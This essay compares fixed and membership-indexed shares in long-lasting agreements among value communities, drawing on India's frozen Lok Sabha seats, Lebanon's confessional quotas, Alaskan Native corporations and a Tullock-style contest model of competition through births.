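# Fixed and Membership-Indexed Shares in Agreements Among Value Communities

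## The two rules and who pays for a new member

A value community is a group of people, or of other minds, who share values and take part in an agreement as one party. It could be a church, a movement of total utilitarians (who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing), or a group that wants to keep nature wild. These communities disagree about what the future is for, and they may never resolve that disagreement by argument. They can still agree on a division, in which each community receives a share (a fraction of some stock of resources, or of the votes in some common body) and uses it according to its own values.

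Whoever signs such a deal speaks for the members a community has on that day, but the deal may last for centuries, or for as long as there are stars to use. In that time members have children, not all of whom keep their parents' values. Outsiders convert, communities expel people, and if minds can run on computers, one member can become a million by copying. Suppose a deal between communities A and B gives A "half, since half of us belong to it". This is clear at signing, but once A has grown to two thirds of everybody, A's heirs will cite the reason to claim two thirds, B's heirs will cite the number to keep A at half, and both will have a fair reading of the text.

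An agreement that doesn't mention membership still sets a rule for how membership changes affect shares, even if its drafters don't notice. "A gets half" keeps A at half however its membership changes, while "everybody gets an equal portion" moves resources towards whichever community grows.

### Proposals to divide the long-term future

Several writers now take seriously the idea of dividing the far future among value systems, mostly with the resources of space in mind. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* explains the interest: almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, and their allocation could have very long-lasting effects. But the essays with the most detailed proposals for a division do not specify how a share should change with later population.

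Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies how the long-term future might go well, comes closest to making a full case for dividing resources. It argues that people probably won't converge on one moral view, even after long reflection with superintelligent advisers, and that trade between views offers more hope. In its main example, most of society wants a world that is good by common-sense standards, and a smaller group holds total utilitarianism. The majority takes the Milky Way, the utilitarians take all the other galaxies within reach, and each group gets close to the best future it can imagine. Superintelligence might also make "iron-clad contracts" possible and let AI delegates spend unlimited time looking for bargains.

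The example works because the majority hardly wants the distant galaxies. Forethought expects much smaller gains where several views are linear in resources, meaning that twice the resources are worth twice as much to each of them. Such views will mostly end up with about what they held before any trade, so their starting share matters a great deal to them. The essay also discusses "asymmetric growth", in which some values spread because their holders save more or have more children, without persuading anyone. It treats this as a forecast about which values might prevail and doesn't address whether a contract should let shares follow such growth.

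*Stratified Utopia*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a similar division. Resources near Earth go to "mundane" values, which human-scale quantities can satisfy, and distant galaxies go to "exotic" values, which can always use more. The post lists five ways the division could come about: a market, a war, a bargain, a single AI system that carries out humanity's idealised wishes, or an autocrat who holds both kinds of value. In each case, the division depends on the relative weight of the two sides "at allocation time", a single date. The post puts the likelihood of the whole outcome at about 5%. It gives only 30% to the premise that the allocation persists once made, partly because today's agreements might not bind entities in the far future. It does not discuss what happens to the shares if one side multiplies after the allocation.

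Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* sets shares by headcount in a toy model of an auction for distant space resources. Only two small groups bid seriously: "bodhisattvas", who hold the correct values and act on them, and "rivals", who want the same resources for competing aims. The model assumes that members of each group have equal resources on average, so the bodhisattvas' share is their number divided by the number of people in both groups. But the auction happens once, and the model has no later period in which the numbers could change.

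The proposal closest to a schedule comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a LessWrong post criticising the scenario's ending, the scenario's supplement on space governance floats the idea of handing out 10% of resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. Later rounds could divide resources according to the headcount at the time. A commenter's first thought was that people would break the process by cloning themselves.

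All of this assumes that someone can hold the parties to the deal. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry an AI that enforces property rights, and optionally contracts, in whatever colony the probe founds. It leaves "very open" what mix of democracy, markets and AI advice should decide how people use the resources. *on owning galaxies* doubts this assumption, arguing that an advanced AI could surely find a legally binding way to get people to sign away their property. If that is right, the choice of share rule makes no difference, but if agreements do hold, the choice will matter for a very long time.

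### Fixed shares and indexed shares

Each community i has a share s_i, and the shares sum to 1. Under a fixed share, s_i is a constant that the parties set at signing. They may base it on headcount, wealth or bargaining strength, but later changes in membership don't affect it.

Under a membership-indexed share, or indexed share for short,

s_i = n_i / N,

where n_i is the community's current membership and N is the current membership of all the communities together. The reference date is the date whose membership count determines the shares. A fixed share that rests on a headcount has one reference date, usually the day of signing. An indexed share gets a new one at every recalculation.

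Environmental policy has a similar pair of rules. *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water* (2024) compares ways to split global quotas among countries. One is "equal per capita", a country's population divided by the world's, which is the indexed formula if someone keeps the count up to date. Another is "grandfathering", which is based on acquired rights. According to the paper, the per-capita rule can also use projected future population, so the reference date is a choice there too. The analogy is imperfect because most people belong to a country by birth or residence, but to a value community by what they value, which can change quickly. Also, a grandfathered quota depends on past use of the resource, not past membership.

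"Fixed share" below always means a fixed fraction of the stock, not a fixed amount. If A and B each hold a fixed half of 1,000 units and the stock grows to 1,200, each receives 600. If it shrinks to 800, each receives 400. If A and B had instead been promised 500 units each, the growth would have left 200 units without an owner, and the shrinkage would have left them owed 1,000 units from a stock of 800. Fractions are therefore much safer to promise in a deal about galaxies that nobody has surveyed yet.

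One more unit of a resource is usually worth about as much as the unit before it, but one more vote may change nothing or decide every outcome. If two communities, A and B, each have 50 members, with one vote per member and simple majority rule, neither can outvote the other. When A gains one member, it has 51 of 101 votes. Its share has risen by only about half a percentage point, but if its members vote together, it wins every vote and B can no longer block anything. Forethought points out that a majority could ban activities or goods that it doesn't especially care about and that a minority values highly. Fixing each community's share at half of the votes would have kept the deadlock, with whatever problems deadlock brings. So a community might reasonably accept indexing for resources and refuse it for votes.

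### One new member

The same two communities, with 50 members each, now divide 1,000 units of a resource. Each community receives 500 units, or 10 per member. Then A adds one member, and the total stays at 1,000 units.

Under fixed shares, A still has 500 units but now has 51 members, so each member's portion falls from 10 to 500/51, or about 9.80. B's members keep their 10 units each. The newcomer's whole portion comes from A's 50 existing members, who each give up about 0.196 units.

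Under indexed shares, A's share rises to 51/101, or 504.95 units, and B's falls to 495.05. Each member of either community now has 1,000/101, or about 9.90 units. Each of the 100 existing members gives up about 0.099 units. Half of them are in B, so B's members supply half of the newcomer's portion, 4.95 of the 9.90 units.

This fall in existing members' portions is dilution. Fixed shares confine it to the community that grew, while indexing spreads it equally across the existing members of every community. Under indexing, outsiders therefore bear a fraction of the loss equal to their fraction of the existing population, 1 − n_A/N. They bear half in the example because the communities are the same size. If A starts with 10 members and B with 90, B's members bear 90% of the loss when someone joins A. For a community as small as A, the choice of rule makes a large difference. One newcomer reduces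 each existing member's portion from 10 to 9.09 if A holds a fixed tenth of the stock, but only to 9.90 under indexing.

The example also assumes that the newcomer adds nothing to the stock. This is about right for galaxies, since a birth doesn't create any, but the results change where people produce things. Suppose the newcomer adds 10 units a year to a yearly stock of 1,000, and the parties divide all of it. Under indexing, everyone still gets 10. Under fixed shares, half of the new 10 units goes to B, so A's members get 505/51, or 9.90, while B's members get 10.10. A's newcomer would have to add 20 units for A's existing members to break even. So a fixed share prevents A's growth from reducing what B's members get, and if new members are productive and their output goes into the common stock, it also gives B part of the benefit.

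### Pooled and per-head use

Whether a community wants to grow depends on what it does with its share. In per-head use, the community divides the share among its members, and each member cares about the size of their portion. The LessWrong post *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* criticizes *AI 2040* with this case in mind. In its account, a thousand galaxies support about a thousand times as many years of life and thought as one galaxy does, so a smaller portion means an earlier death.

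In pooled use, the community spends its share on common aims, and each member cares about the total. For example, a community might want as many happy beings as possible to exist, or as many galaxies as possible left untouched. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes such goods, which everyone who cares about them values whether or not they contributed. An untouched galaxy is worth no less to existing members when another joins.

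The table gives the result of A's one new member for each combination, with both communities using their shares in the same way.

| Rule and use | Existing members of A | Members of B | Effect of A's growth on A's existing members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share, pooled use | total stays at 500 | total stays at 500 | none |
| Fixed share, per-head use | portion falls from 10 to 9.80 | portion stays at 10 | loss |
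| Indexed share, pooled use | total rises from 500 to 504.95 | total falls from 500 to 495.05 | gain |
| Indexed share, per-head use | portion falls from 10 to 9.90 | portion falls from 10 to 9.90 | loss, about half as large |

Indexing rewards growth in only one of the four cases, when members care about the community's total. Someone who cares only about a personal portion loses from the newcomer under either rule. Indexing halves that loss, so such a member has less reason to keep newcomers out but still no reason to bring them in. Indexed shares therefore set off a contest for members, in which communities waste resources on growth, only where communities pool or where the people who decide about growth care about the total even though the ordinary members don't.

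Forethought's simple model of when groups of people pool their resources also applies to value communities. Each person values a unit of private spending at 1 and a unit of common spending at some smaller number m, and a group of N people gains from paying for the common good only if N is at least 1/m. For a community of 50, pooling is worthwhile if each member values a unit of common spending at least a fiftieth as much as a private unit. A community of a million would pool for a cause that its members value only a millionth as much as their own affairs. If the model is even roughly right, large communities with any real common purpose have reason to pool much of what they get, which places them in the row of the table where indexing rewards growth.

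Most members of A will probably care about both their own portion and, to some degree, everything A controls. For them, a newcomer is still a loss under fixed shares, because the portion shrinks and the total stays the same. Under indexing, a member gives up 0.099 units of portion while the total rises by 4.95, so the newcomer is welcome if the member values a unit of the total at more than a fiftieth of a unit of portion. At that rate, A's 500 units together matter as much to the member as their own 10. This is a fairly demanding level of concern, but less is needed as the rest of the world gets bigger. With ten communities of 50 members, the total need matter only a ninth as much as the portion, because nine tenths of the newcomer's portion comes from other communities.

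Dilution bothers members who can always use more resources, but others will hardly notice it. The mundane values described in *Stratified Utopia* saturate at human-scale quantities, so a person who holds only those values and has a galaxy to live on can share it with a great many newcomers before feeling the loss.

The two communities may also use their shares differently. Suppose A pools its share and B divides its share per head. Under indexing, A gains from each newcomer it adds, while B's members lose. B's members would lose again if B responded by adding newcomers of its own. Under fixed shares, neither community's size affects what the other receives.

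## Fixed shares: dilution, exclusion and pressure to reopen the deal

Fixed shares don't change with membership, so communities have no reason to compete for members to increase their shares, or to worry that others' birth rates or conversion campaigns will reduce their own. A community may still want new members because it thinks more people should hold its values or because new members would produce things.

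Fixed shares are also predictable, which matters most to communities whose plans are hard to undo. Suppose A and B have 50 members each and divide 1,000 galaxies equally, and A plans to leave its 500 untouched forever. If A later loses half its members, indexing cuts its share to 25/75, or a third, and A must hand over about 167 galaxies. Once B has settled them, A cannot get them back untouched, even if its membership recovers. With a fixed share, A could leave all 500 untouched even if it had few members left.

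Fixed shares have two drawbacks. Newcomers to a community dilute the portion of each existing member, and the communities' shares drift out of proportion to their membership.

### Keeping people out

When a community divides a fixed share equally among its members, each member gains if someone leaves and loses if someone joins. If 30 of A's 50 members expel the other 20, A's 500 units go to 30 people, and each portion rises from 10 to 16.67, wherever the expelled members go. If shares are indexed to membership, A's share falls too, and the 30 gain only if the expelled members drop out of the count altogether. In that case, A has 30 of the 80 remaining members and receives 375 units, or 12.5 each. If the 20 instead join B or set up their own community, they still count towards the total, so A receives 300 units and each portion stays at 10.

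A majority of 16 of the 30 could go further and expel the other 14, leaving themselves 31.25 units each. Real majorities mostly hold back, partly because people care about each other and partly because anyone in the majority might later be in the minority. A community that pools its share gains no units by expelling a member, since its total stays the same. But value communities are unusually easy to narrow, because membership depends on what people believe and a majority that wants fewer members can always tighten the test of belief. Turning away people who haven't joined yet is even easier, because they have no vote.

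Congress wrote a rule of this second kind into the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971. The Act settled Native land claims in Alaska with about 44 million acres and $962.5 million. Congress gave the land and money to new corporations rather than to tribal governments. Most of these corporations were owned by the Natives of a single region or village. Each eligible Native alive on 18 December 1971, the day the Act became law, could enroll and receive 100 shares of stock in a regional corporation. Anyone born later received none, and could own stock only if a relative passed some on. The same enrolment determines how the regions share income. Each regional corporation in the state must divide 70% of its income from timber and minerals among all of them, in proportion to the number of Natives who enrolled in each region.

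The cut-off soon divided families, since a sister born in 1970 was a shareholder and her brother born in 1972 was not. Congress amended the Act in the late 1980s to let the corporations issue stock to Natives born after the cut-off if existing shareholders, whose own shares would be diluted, voted for it. Several regional corporations, including NANA, Doyon, Sealaska and Calista, have since admitted later-born members, and others have not. Some of the new stock lapses when its holder dies, so that the number of shares doesn't grow with every generation.

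These votes count against the simplest prediction, that incumbents who divide a fixed amount will always exclude newcomers. But the newcomers in Alaska were mostly the shareholders' children and grandchildren. A value community might be less willing to make the same sacrifice for converts it had never met, or for copies of a digital mind (a mind that runs on computer hardware). The Alaskan corporations also run businesses, so the amount they divide can grow, and the original stock belongs to individuals who can leave it to their heirs. A deal that gives a share to the community as a whole needn't work that way.

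Native American tribes in the rest of the United States have long disputed the expulsion of existing members. Federally recognised tribes decide their own membership, and the Supreme Court's decision in *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978) left federal courts little room to review their choices. Under the Indian Gaming Regulatory Act of 1988, a tribe with a casino may pay part of the profits to its members in equal amounts if the federal government has approved its plan. The casino earns about the same whether the tribe has 900 members or 1,000, so these payments are close to a fixed share divided per head. When a tribe removes someone from its rolls (disenrollment), the remaining members can receive more.

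The Pechanga Band in southern California, which owns a large casino, disenrolled members of two extended families in 2004 and 2006 and stopped their payments. Disenrolled people there and in other tribes have blamed greed. Tribal governments usually answer that they are correcting errors in old rolls, and that the people they removed never had the required ancestry. The payments do create an incentive to remove members, but that doesn't establish that the incentive drives the decisions. Tribes removed members long before there were casinos, some tribes that make no such payments have removed members too, and most tribes with casinos haven't. The Federated Indians of Graton Rancheria, a California tribe that also has a casino, bars disenrollment in its constitution. Feuds between families and contests for tribal office could explain many of the cases. The payments probably raise the stakes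 of quarrels that began for other reasons, though only a careful comparison of paying and non-paying tribes could confirm that.

A tribe is also a self-governing political community based on descent, so a disenrolled person loses much more than money. Someone expelled from a value community would keep their values and could join others who share them, but under a fixed share they would lose any claim on the resources. A deal could remove the motive for expulsion by letting expelled members take their portion with them, but the share would then no longer be entirely fixed.

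### Shares that drift from numbers

The distance between a set of fixed shares and the shares that indexing would give is

D = ½ Σ |s_i − n_i/N|,

where s_i is community i's fixed share, n_i its current membership and N everybody's. The formula adds up the gaps and halves the sum, because one community's excess is another's shortfall. If A and B each hold a fixed half and A has grown to two thirds of the population, D is one sixth, meaning that a sixth of the stock would change hands under indexing. Shares based on headcount start with D at zero. After that, D can rise or fall, but it keeps rising for as long as one community goes on outgrowing the other.

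Lebanon divides its parliamentary seats between religious communities. A census taken under French rule in 1932 showed a narrow Christian majority, and Lebanon has not held an official census since. Under the National Pact of 1943, an unwritten understanding between Christian and Muslim leaders, Christians received six seats for every five for Muslims. Over the following decades Muslims had more children and Christians were more likely to emigrate, and by most estimates Muslims were a clear majority by the time civil war broke out in 1975. The Taif Agreement of 1989, which led to the end of the war, gave each side half the seats.

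Muslim demands for a larger share of power were certainly among the grievances behind the war, but armed Palestinian groups, foreign governments and the poverty of much of the Muslim population also played a part. The settlement did little to correct the drift between seats and population. It replaced one fixed share with another, lowering the Christian share of seats from 54.5% to 50%, which was still well above the Christian share of the population on most estimates. The parties described parity as a stage on the way to a parliament without religious quotas, but it is still in force.

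Lebanon's lack of a new census is a side effect of freezing the shares. Fixed shares, unlike indexed ones, can run for generations on an old count, and everybody who benefits from that count has a reason to prevent a new one. The Lebanese have to argue about how far the shares have drifted from the population without an official number to settle it. Value communities might be in the same position, though they would differ from Lebanon's communities in two ways. Most Lebanese belong to a religious community by birth and official registration, while people can change their values without telling anyone. Lebanon's communities also live side by side and have been able to fight each other over the terms, which may not be true of communities in different galaxies.

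### India's seat freeze

India's frozen seats are much better documented, because India continued to hold censuses. The constitution gives each state seats in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, in proportion to its population, and calls for a new allocation after every census. This is an indexed share with a new reference date every ten years. India reallocated seats after the censuses of 1951, 1961 and 1971. In 1976, Indira Gandhi's government, ruling under emergency powers, had the constitution amended to keep the allocation based on the 1971 census until after the 2001 census. Tillin, Vaishnav and Robaina explain in *Delimitation After Defeat* (2026) that she was concerned that states would lose seats for having reduced their birth rates. A later amendment extended the freeze to the first census after 2026.

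Since 1971, the population of Bihar, a poor state in the north, has grown by roughly 215%, while that of Kerala, in the far south, has grown by only 70%. Political scientists call D in the formula above the Samuels-Snyder index when they apply it to a legislature. Tillin and colleagues put it at about 8% for the Lok Sabha, or 44 of its 543 seats. Uttar Pradesh and Bihar each have a share of seats about two percentage points below their share of the population. Tamil Nadu's share of seats is about two points above its population share, and Kerala's is about one point above.

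Hindustan Times has traced the divergence by comparing the population of the mostly northern "Hindi belt" with that of the five southern states. The seat column in the table below comes from state figures in *Issues for Consideration* (Surya and Sriram, 2026), a briefing from the Indian institute PRS Legislative Research. By those figures, the Hindi belt has 216 seats and the south has 129.

| Year | Hindi belt's population, as a multiple of the south's | Hindi belt's seats, as a multiple of the south's |
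|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1.64 | 1.67 |
| 1991 | 1.80 | 1.67 |
| 2011 | 2.17 | 1.67 |
| 2036 (official projection) | 2.63 | 1.67 if the freeze lasts |

The newspaper's list of seat shares gives the south 5.2% and the small states and union territories 23.8%. The two figures are evidently swapped, since the south's 129 of 543 seats is 23.8%.

So the allocation fitted the two regions almost perfectly when it was new, and the fit has worsened with every census. Northern critics of the freeze complain about a per-head portion, the weight of each person's vote, which has fallen in Bihar as expected under dilution. Southern leaders care about a total, the size of their state's delegation in a parliament that decides by majority. Kerala's chief minister called the prospect of a new allocation a "sword of Damocles" over the southern states, while Tamil Nadu's spoke of a "massive historic injustice".

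Besides drift, fiscal transfers make the frozen seats hard to revise. The southern states produce a disproportionate share of India's output and finance transfers to the poorer, more populous north. According to Tillin and colleagues, this has worked as an informal balance for decades, in which the south has more seats than its population justifies and the north receives more of the money. Returning to seats by population would take away the south's extra seats but leave the north's transfers in place, so reopening the seats means reopening the money as well. Parties to other long-lived deals would probably also build arrangements around their fixed shares, and each arrangement would give someone a new reason to resist a change.

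The adjustment also gets bigger the longer India puts it off. In a house of 543, returning to proportion on the 2001 census would have moved 19 seats between states. On the 2011 census it would move about 26, and on projections for 2026, which are uncertain, 36. Surya and Sriram estimate from the 2011 figures that Tamil Nadu would fall from 39 seats to 32 and Kerala from 20 to 15, while Uttar Pradesh would rise from 80 to 89. Hindustan Times points out that both the Hindi belt and the south lost seat share in the 1976 allocation, and that both were content with this. Those changes were small because only about a decade had passed since the previous one. Small changes at every census seem easier for the losing states to accept than a freeze followed by fifty years of change at once.

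### The bills of 2026

The freeze was due to end with the first census after 2026, and the government tried to settle the matter before then. In April 2026 it introduced a constitutional amendment, the 131st Amendment Bill, that would have raised the maximum size of the Lok Sabha from 550 to 850 and made way for a rule, passed in 2023 but not yet in use, that reserves a third of the seats for women. Ministers promised that every state would get 50% more seats, which would have kept each state's share the same, but the bill's text did not provide for this. Surya and Sriram note that it removed the 1971 base, returned to allocating seats in proportion to population, and let parliament decide by simple majority when to reallocate seats and which census to use. A companion bill specified the latest published census, that of 2011.

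A government with an ordinary majority could therefore have chosen the reference date and so decided who gained. Late in the debate, the home minister, Amit Shah, offered to come back within the hour with an amendment guaranteeing the shares, but the vote went ahead without one. On 17 April the bill received 298 votes in favour and 230 against, which Hindustan Times (2026) reports was 54 votes short of the two thirds that a constitutional amendment needs.

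The government returned in December with the 132nd Amendment Bill, which this time included the guarantee in its text. Every state gets about 50% more seats, with small differences from rounding, and keeps its share from the 1971 census until 2051. The Lok Sabha passed the bill by 363 votes to 166 on 1 December, and the upper house, the Rajya Sabha, passed it by 177 to 65 on 3 December. Mint (2026) describes how the government won over some regional parties. The DMK, from Tamil Nadu, supported the bill after its leader, M. K. Stalin, obtained written commitments that the state would keep its 7.18% of the seats and that the 1971 base would last another 25 years. The BJD, from Odisha, gave its support after the government agreed to 32 seats for its state.

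The DMK's condition is good evidence that communities highly value the predictability of a fixed share. Its leaders had good reason to expect a growing majority to use any discretion against them, and they insisted on a written percentage. The evidence isn't conclusive, because parties trade votes for many reasons and the women's quota was popular in its own right. But even among the bill's opponents, few objected to the freeze itself. Outlook India (2026) reports that P. Chidambaram, who spoke against the package for the Congress party, wanted the Lok Sabha to stay at 543 seats for another 25 years.

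The amendment is not yet law. At least 14 of India's 28 state legislatures must ratify it before the president can assent, and IANS's *Rajya Sabha asks states to ratify constitution 132nd Amendment Bill 2026* (2026) reported on 4 December that the Rajya Sabha's secretariat had asked all of them to do so. Each legislature needs only a simple majority, and the constitution sets no deadline, according to Outlook India's *Delimitation Bills Passed By Parliament, But Implementation Is Still Far Off* (2026). Ratification looks likely. The ruling alliance governs 20 of the states, and one of them, Chhattisgarh, called a special session of its assembly for 7 and 8 December to ratify the bill, as The New Indian Express' *Chhattisgarh to convene special Assembly session on December 7-8* (2026) reported.

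If the amendment takes effect, India will have kept one set of shares for 75 years. Milan Vaishnav and Andy Robaina, who also worked on *Delimitation After Defeat*, work out the consequences in Hindustan Times' *A bigger Lok Sabha, a wider imbalance*. In 2029 the average member of parliament from Bihar would represent about 2.3 million people and the average member from Kerala about 1.2 million, so a vote in Kerala would count about 1.9 times as much as one in Bihar. By 2051 it would count about 2.4 times as much, although they call the projections behind that figure highly speculative.

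These ratios are small compared with what could happen in a very long-lasting deal. Since 1971, Bihar's population has outgrown Kerala's by a little over 1% a year. If two communities of equal size agreed to fixed, equal shares and one then outgrew the other at that rate for 500 years, each member of the slower-growing community would have more than 250 times as much as each member of the faster-growing one. India probably won't see anything like that, since fertility has been falling in the north too, including in every Hindi-belt state between 2011 and 2023. Communities with different views about having children, or about copying themselves, might grow at different rates for much longer.

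Sudden changes can also make an old count wrong. The Quint's *Why Freezing Population for Delimitation Raises Concerns for SC/ST Seats* describes a debate from December 1948, when the assembly that wrote India's constitution considered whether to rely on the 1941 census. The partition of British India in 1947 had driven millions of people across the new borders, so the figures were badly out of date after only seven years. B. R. Ambedkar, who led the drafting, warned that some communities would get too much representation and others none. Value communities could face equally sudden shocks, for example if a large church split or a movement lost half its members in a scandal.

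Judging by this record, drift alone doesn't reopen a deal. The northern states were the obvious ones to press for a new allocation, but they mostly didn't. The researchers' main explanation is that the BJP, which governs the country and most of these states, wanted its larger parliament and its women's quota more than it wanted a fight with the south. They also cite the scholar Pranay Kotasthane's suggestion that southern leaders may be more motivated to defend the seats they have than northern leaders are to win new ones. If he is right, fixed shares have some natural protection, because the people who would lose from a change fight harder than the people who would gain. The expiry date in the text reopened the question each time. Parliament had to decide again around 2001 and in 2026, and both times it chose to wait another 25 years.

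A deal among value communities might lack this protection. India's national parties have voters in the north and the south and can trade one region's interests against another's, but a community of people with the same values has no such party inside it. Indian states also can't expel their residents, and people change states by moving house, so the freeze didn't encourage exclusion. The seats are votes in a common parliament, where an under-represented state can still find allies, but a community with too few galaxies for its numbers has to persuade other owners to give some up, or take them. If AI guardians of the kind Forethought proposes enforced the contract, the community couldn't take them, and the gap would last as long as the guardians did.

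### Whether the freeze lowered birth rates

India's officials defended the freeze as a way to limit population growth as well as a matter of fairness. The statement of reasons for *The Constitution (Eighty Fourth Amendment) Act, 2002* (2002) describes the original 1976 measure as one "to boost family planning norms", and it justifies the extension as a motivation for state governments to stabilise their populations. If that worked, a fixed share would not only avoid rewarding growth but also slow it.

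There are good reasons to doubt that the freeze lowered birth rates. Under the old rule, a state that brought down its birth rate risked losing seats. The freeze removed that penalty but added no reward, since a state keeps its seats whether its birth rate falls or not. At most, it could stop discouraging governments that already wanted smaller families. But couples decide how many children to have, and with about 2.2 million people per seat at the 2011 census, no couple could have affected their state's delegation under either rule.

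Birth rates alone can't show what effect the freeze had, because it has applied to every state since 1976. It therefore can't explain why Kerala's population growth slowed early while Bihar's stayed high for decades. Comparing India before and after 1976 wouldn't isolate the freeze's effect either, because the emergency government carried out a mass sterilisation campaign in the same years. Researchers would need to know what state governments would have spent on family planning if seats had still depended on population, and evidence on that is hard to find.

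Scholars of India's falling birth rates mostly debate what caused the decline, rather than whether the allocation of parliamentary seats influenced state policy. Mehrotra (2026), in *Delimitation after 2026*, credits state policy and thinks the states that acted early deserve protection or even extra seats. By his account, the historian Ravi K. Mishra holds that these states merely entered the transition to smaller families sooner. Mehrotra counters with evidence that spending on health, female literacy and reproductive services can speed up a fall in fertility. Such spending may well have that effect, but southern governments had many reasons to build clinics and schools that were unrelated to seats in parliament.

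According to Mishra's history, as summarised in ThePrint's column *Population panic and Bimaru fears locked India’s seats*, the south grew faster than the north in the nine decades before 1971, the reference date for the freeze. Kerala's share of the national population rose from less than 2.5% in 1881 to 3.89% in 1971, then fell to 2.76% by 2011, while Bihar's fell until 1971 and rose afterwards. The freeze therefore fixed seats when Kerala's share was at its peak and Bihar's was near its low point. On this account, Kerala has extra seats partly because it grew earlier, which the drafters are unlikely to have intended. Any community that can influence the reference date of a fixed share will want the year when its numbers are highest relative to the others.

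People may have fewer children when their own access to political power depends on it. From 1992 onwards, 11 Indian states barred people with more than two children from standing in local elections. Ideas for India's *Impact of the two child limit for local politicians* reports that the law significantly reduced fertility in the general population of those states and worsened the ratio of girls to boys at birth in upper-caste families. Under population-based seats, by contrast, the effect of a third child is spread over a whole state, and the parents would never notice it.

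Southern politicians have nevertheless begun to call for more births. The India Forum's *South Indian politicians want larger families* reports that in October 2024 Tamil Nadu's chief minister suggested, with some sarcasm, that couples consider having 16 children. His counterpart in Andhra Pradesh asked women to have at least two and suggested a law that would allow only people with more than two to run in local elections. A member of parliament from that state's ruling party offered 50,000 rupees from his salary for a third child if it was a girl, and a cow if it was a boy. Concern about losing seats was probably one reason for these appeals, since the freeze was then due to expire within a few years. The India Forum finds little evidence that such incentives can reverse a fall in fertility.

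## Indexed shares and competition through births

Politicians in southern India called for larger families when they expected seats to be allocated by population again. Under an indexed share, every community that pools its resources has a lasting reason to do the same, and its rivals have a reason to respond. A simple model gives the amount they would all spend on growth, but it is much harder to say whether people would have more children as a result.

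### A model of the contest

The economist Gordon Tullock studied contests in which each contestant's chance of winning the prize equals its fraction of the contestants' total spending. An indexed share follows the same formula, with members in place of spending, but gives each community that fraction of the prize rather than a chance at all of it.

Suppose k equal communities divide a stock worth V units. Community i adds n_i members at a cost of c units each and receives V n_i / N, where N is the number of members that all the communities add. After paying for its new members, it has

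V n_i / N − c n_i.

One more member raises what the community receives by V(N − n_i)/N². The community gains by adding members until this amount has fallen to c. If every community adds the same number n, then N = kn and the condition becomes V(k − 1)/(k²n) = c, which gives

n = V(k − 1) / (k²c).

At this point no community can do better by adding more or fewer members while the others keep to n. Together they spend kcn = V(k − 1)/k. The table gives the results for V = 100 and c = 1.

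| Communities | Members each one adds | Units spent in total | Units each one has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Two communities use half of the stock to add members, and each still ends with half of the total. Ten communities use 90%. All would be better off if they all added fewer members, but none gains by holding back alone. Suppose A and B agree to add one member each, leaving each with 49 units. If A breaks the agreement and adds nine instead, it receives 90 of the 100 units and has 81 left.

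Total spending doesn't depend on c. If each new member costs half as much, each community adds twice as many.

The model assumes that each community pools its share, because communities that divide their shares per head lose from growth under either rule. It also leaves out existing members, treats new members purely as a cost, and assumes that this cost is the same for every community, which is unlikely once some communities can copy digital minds.

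The contest is milder when the communities already have members. In the earlier example, A and B have 50 members each and divide 1,000 units. One more member would raise A's share by 4.95 units, so neither community gains from growth if adding a member takes more than about 5 units. If it takes 1 unit, each community grows from 50 members to 250. Together they use 400 units to grow, and their shares are still equal.

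When a small community grows, outsiders bear most of the dilution, so small communities gain the most from each birth. At 10 units per head, a new member brings about 9 units to a community with a tenth of the population, but only 1 unit to a community with nine tenths. The incentive to have children also depends on the size of each person's share. In a division of the reachable universe, a share might be something like a whole galaxy, far more than the resources needed to raise a child.

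Many communities would value new members apart from their effect on the share. Total utilitarians want there to be more happy beings, and many religious communities welcome children. Suppose A and B each value a new life at half a unit, so that a member who costs 1 unit has a net cost of half a unit. With V = 100, each community now adds 50 members instead of 25, and together they spend all 100 units. They value the 100 new lives at 50 units, so they are 50 units worse off than if neither had spent anything on growth. This is the same loss as before, because the lower net cost led them to add more members.

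Without the contest they would have added nobody, since they value each new life less than the resources it requires. A community that values a new life more than those resources would add members under fixed shares too, so indexing doesn't cause that spending. The contest is worst for communities whose aims don't depend on population size. A community that wants to leave galaxies untouched has to spend resources on newcomers just to keep its share, and it gets nothing else it wants from them.

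### Parents' costs and the community's gain

In the model, each community chooses how many members to add, but in practice couples decide whether to have children. Suppose parents give up 3 units to raise a child in the example with 50 members each. The child brings A 4.95 units, so A as a whole gains. But if each member values a unit of A's total at a fiftieth of a unit of their own, the larger share is worth only about 0.1 units to each parent, or 0.2 to the couple. That is unlikely to persuade a couple who don't already want a child. In a community of a million, one birth would change the share too little for any parent to consider.

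A community that wants more births therefore has to close the gap between what parents pay and what the community gains. It can subsidise parents or rely on norms, for example by honouring large families and disapproving of contraception. Norms cost the community very little money, but parents still pay to raise the children.

Subsidies are expensive because most of the money goes to parents who would have had the child anyway. *Reversing fertility decline in Japan with foreign pro-natalist policies, 1990–2035*, a systematic review, collects estimates for several countries. After Australia introduced a one-time payment for each birth in 2004, fertility rose by 12.8%. Spain's payment of 2,500 euros, which ran from 2007 to 2010, raised fertility by 4.7%, and fertility fell by 5.7% after the government cancelled it. In Canada, payments ranging from $500 for a first child to $8,000 for a third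 were associated with increases of 4.4% to 9%.

If a subsidy raises births by 10%, the community pays for eleven births to get one that wouldn't otherwise have happened. If each child brings the community 4.95 units, it can pay at most 0.45 units per birth without a net loss, or 15% of the parents' cost in the example. The parents still have the money, but a community that pools its share can no longer spend it on its common aims.

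Small effects on births can still determine the shares in a long-lasting deal. If A and B start out equal, A has 10% more children per person in every generation, and all the children keep their parents' values, A makes up 72% of the population after ten generations. B can keep the shares equal by paying its own parents, but then both communities bear the cost for as long as the deal lasts.

### Alaska's dividend

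Since 1982 Alaska has paid nearly all its residents, including children, an equal yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. The state pays individuals rather than communities, so the scheme isn't a test of whether people would have children to increase their community's share. But an Alaskan family is in much the same position as a very small community with an indexed share. When a child is born, the family receives another full dividend, and other residents bear almost all of the resulting dilution.

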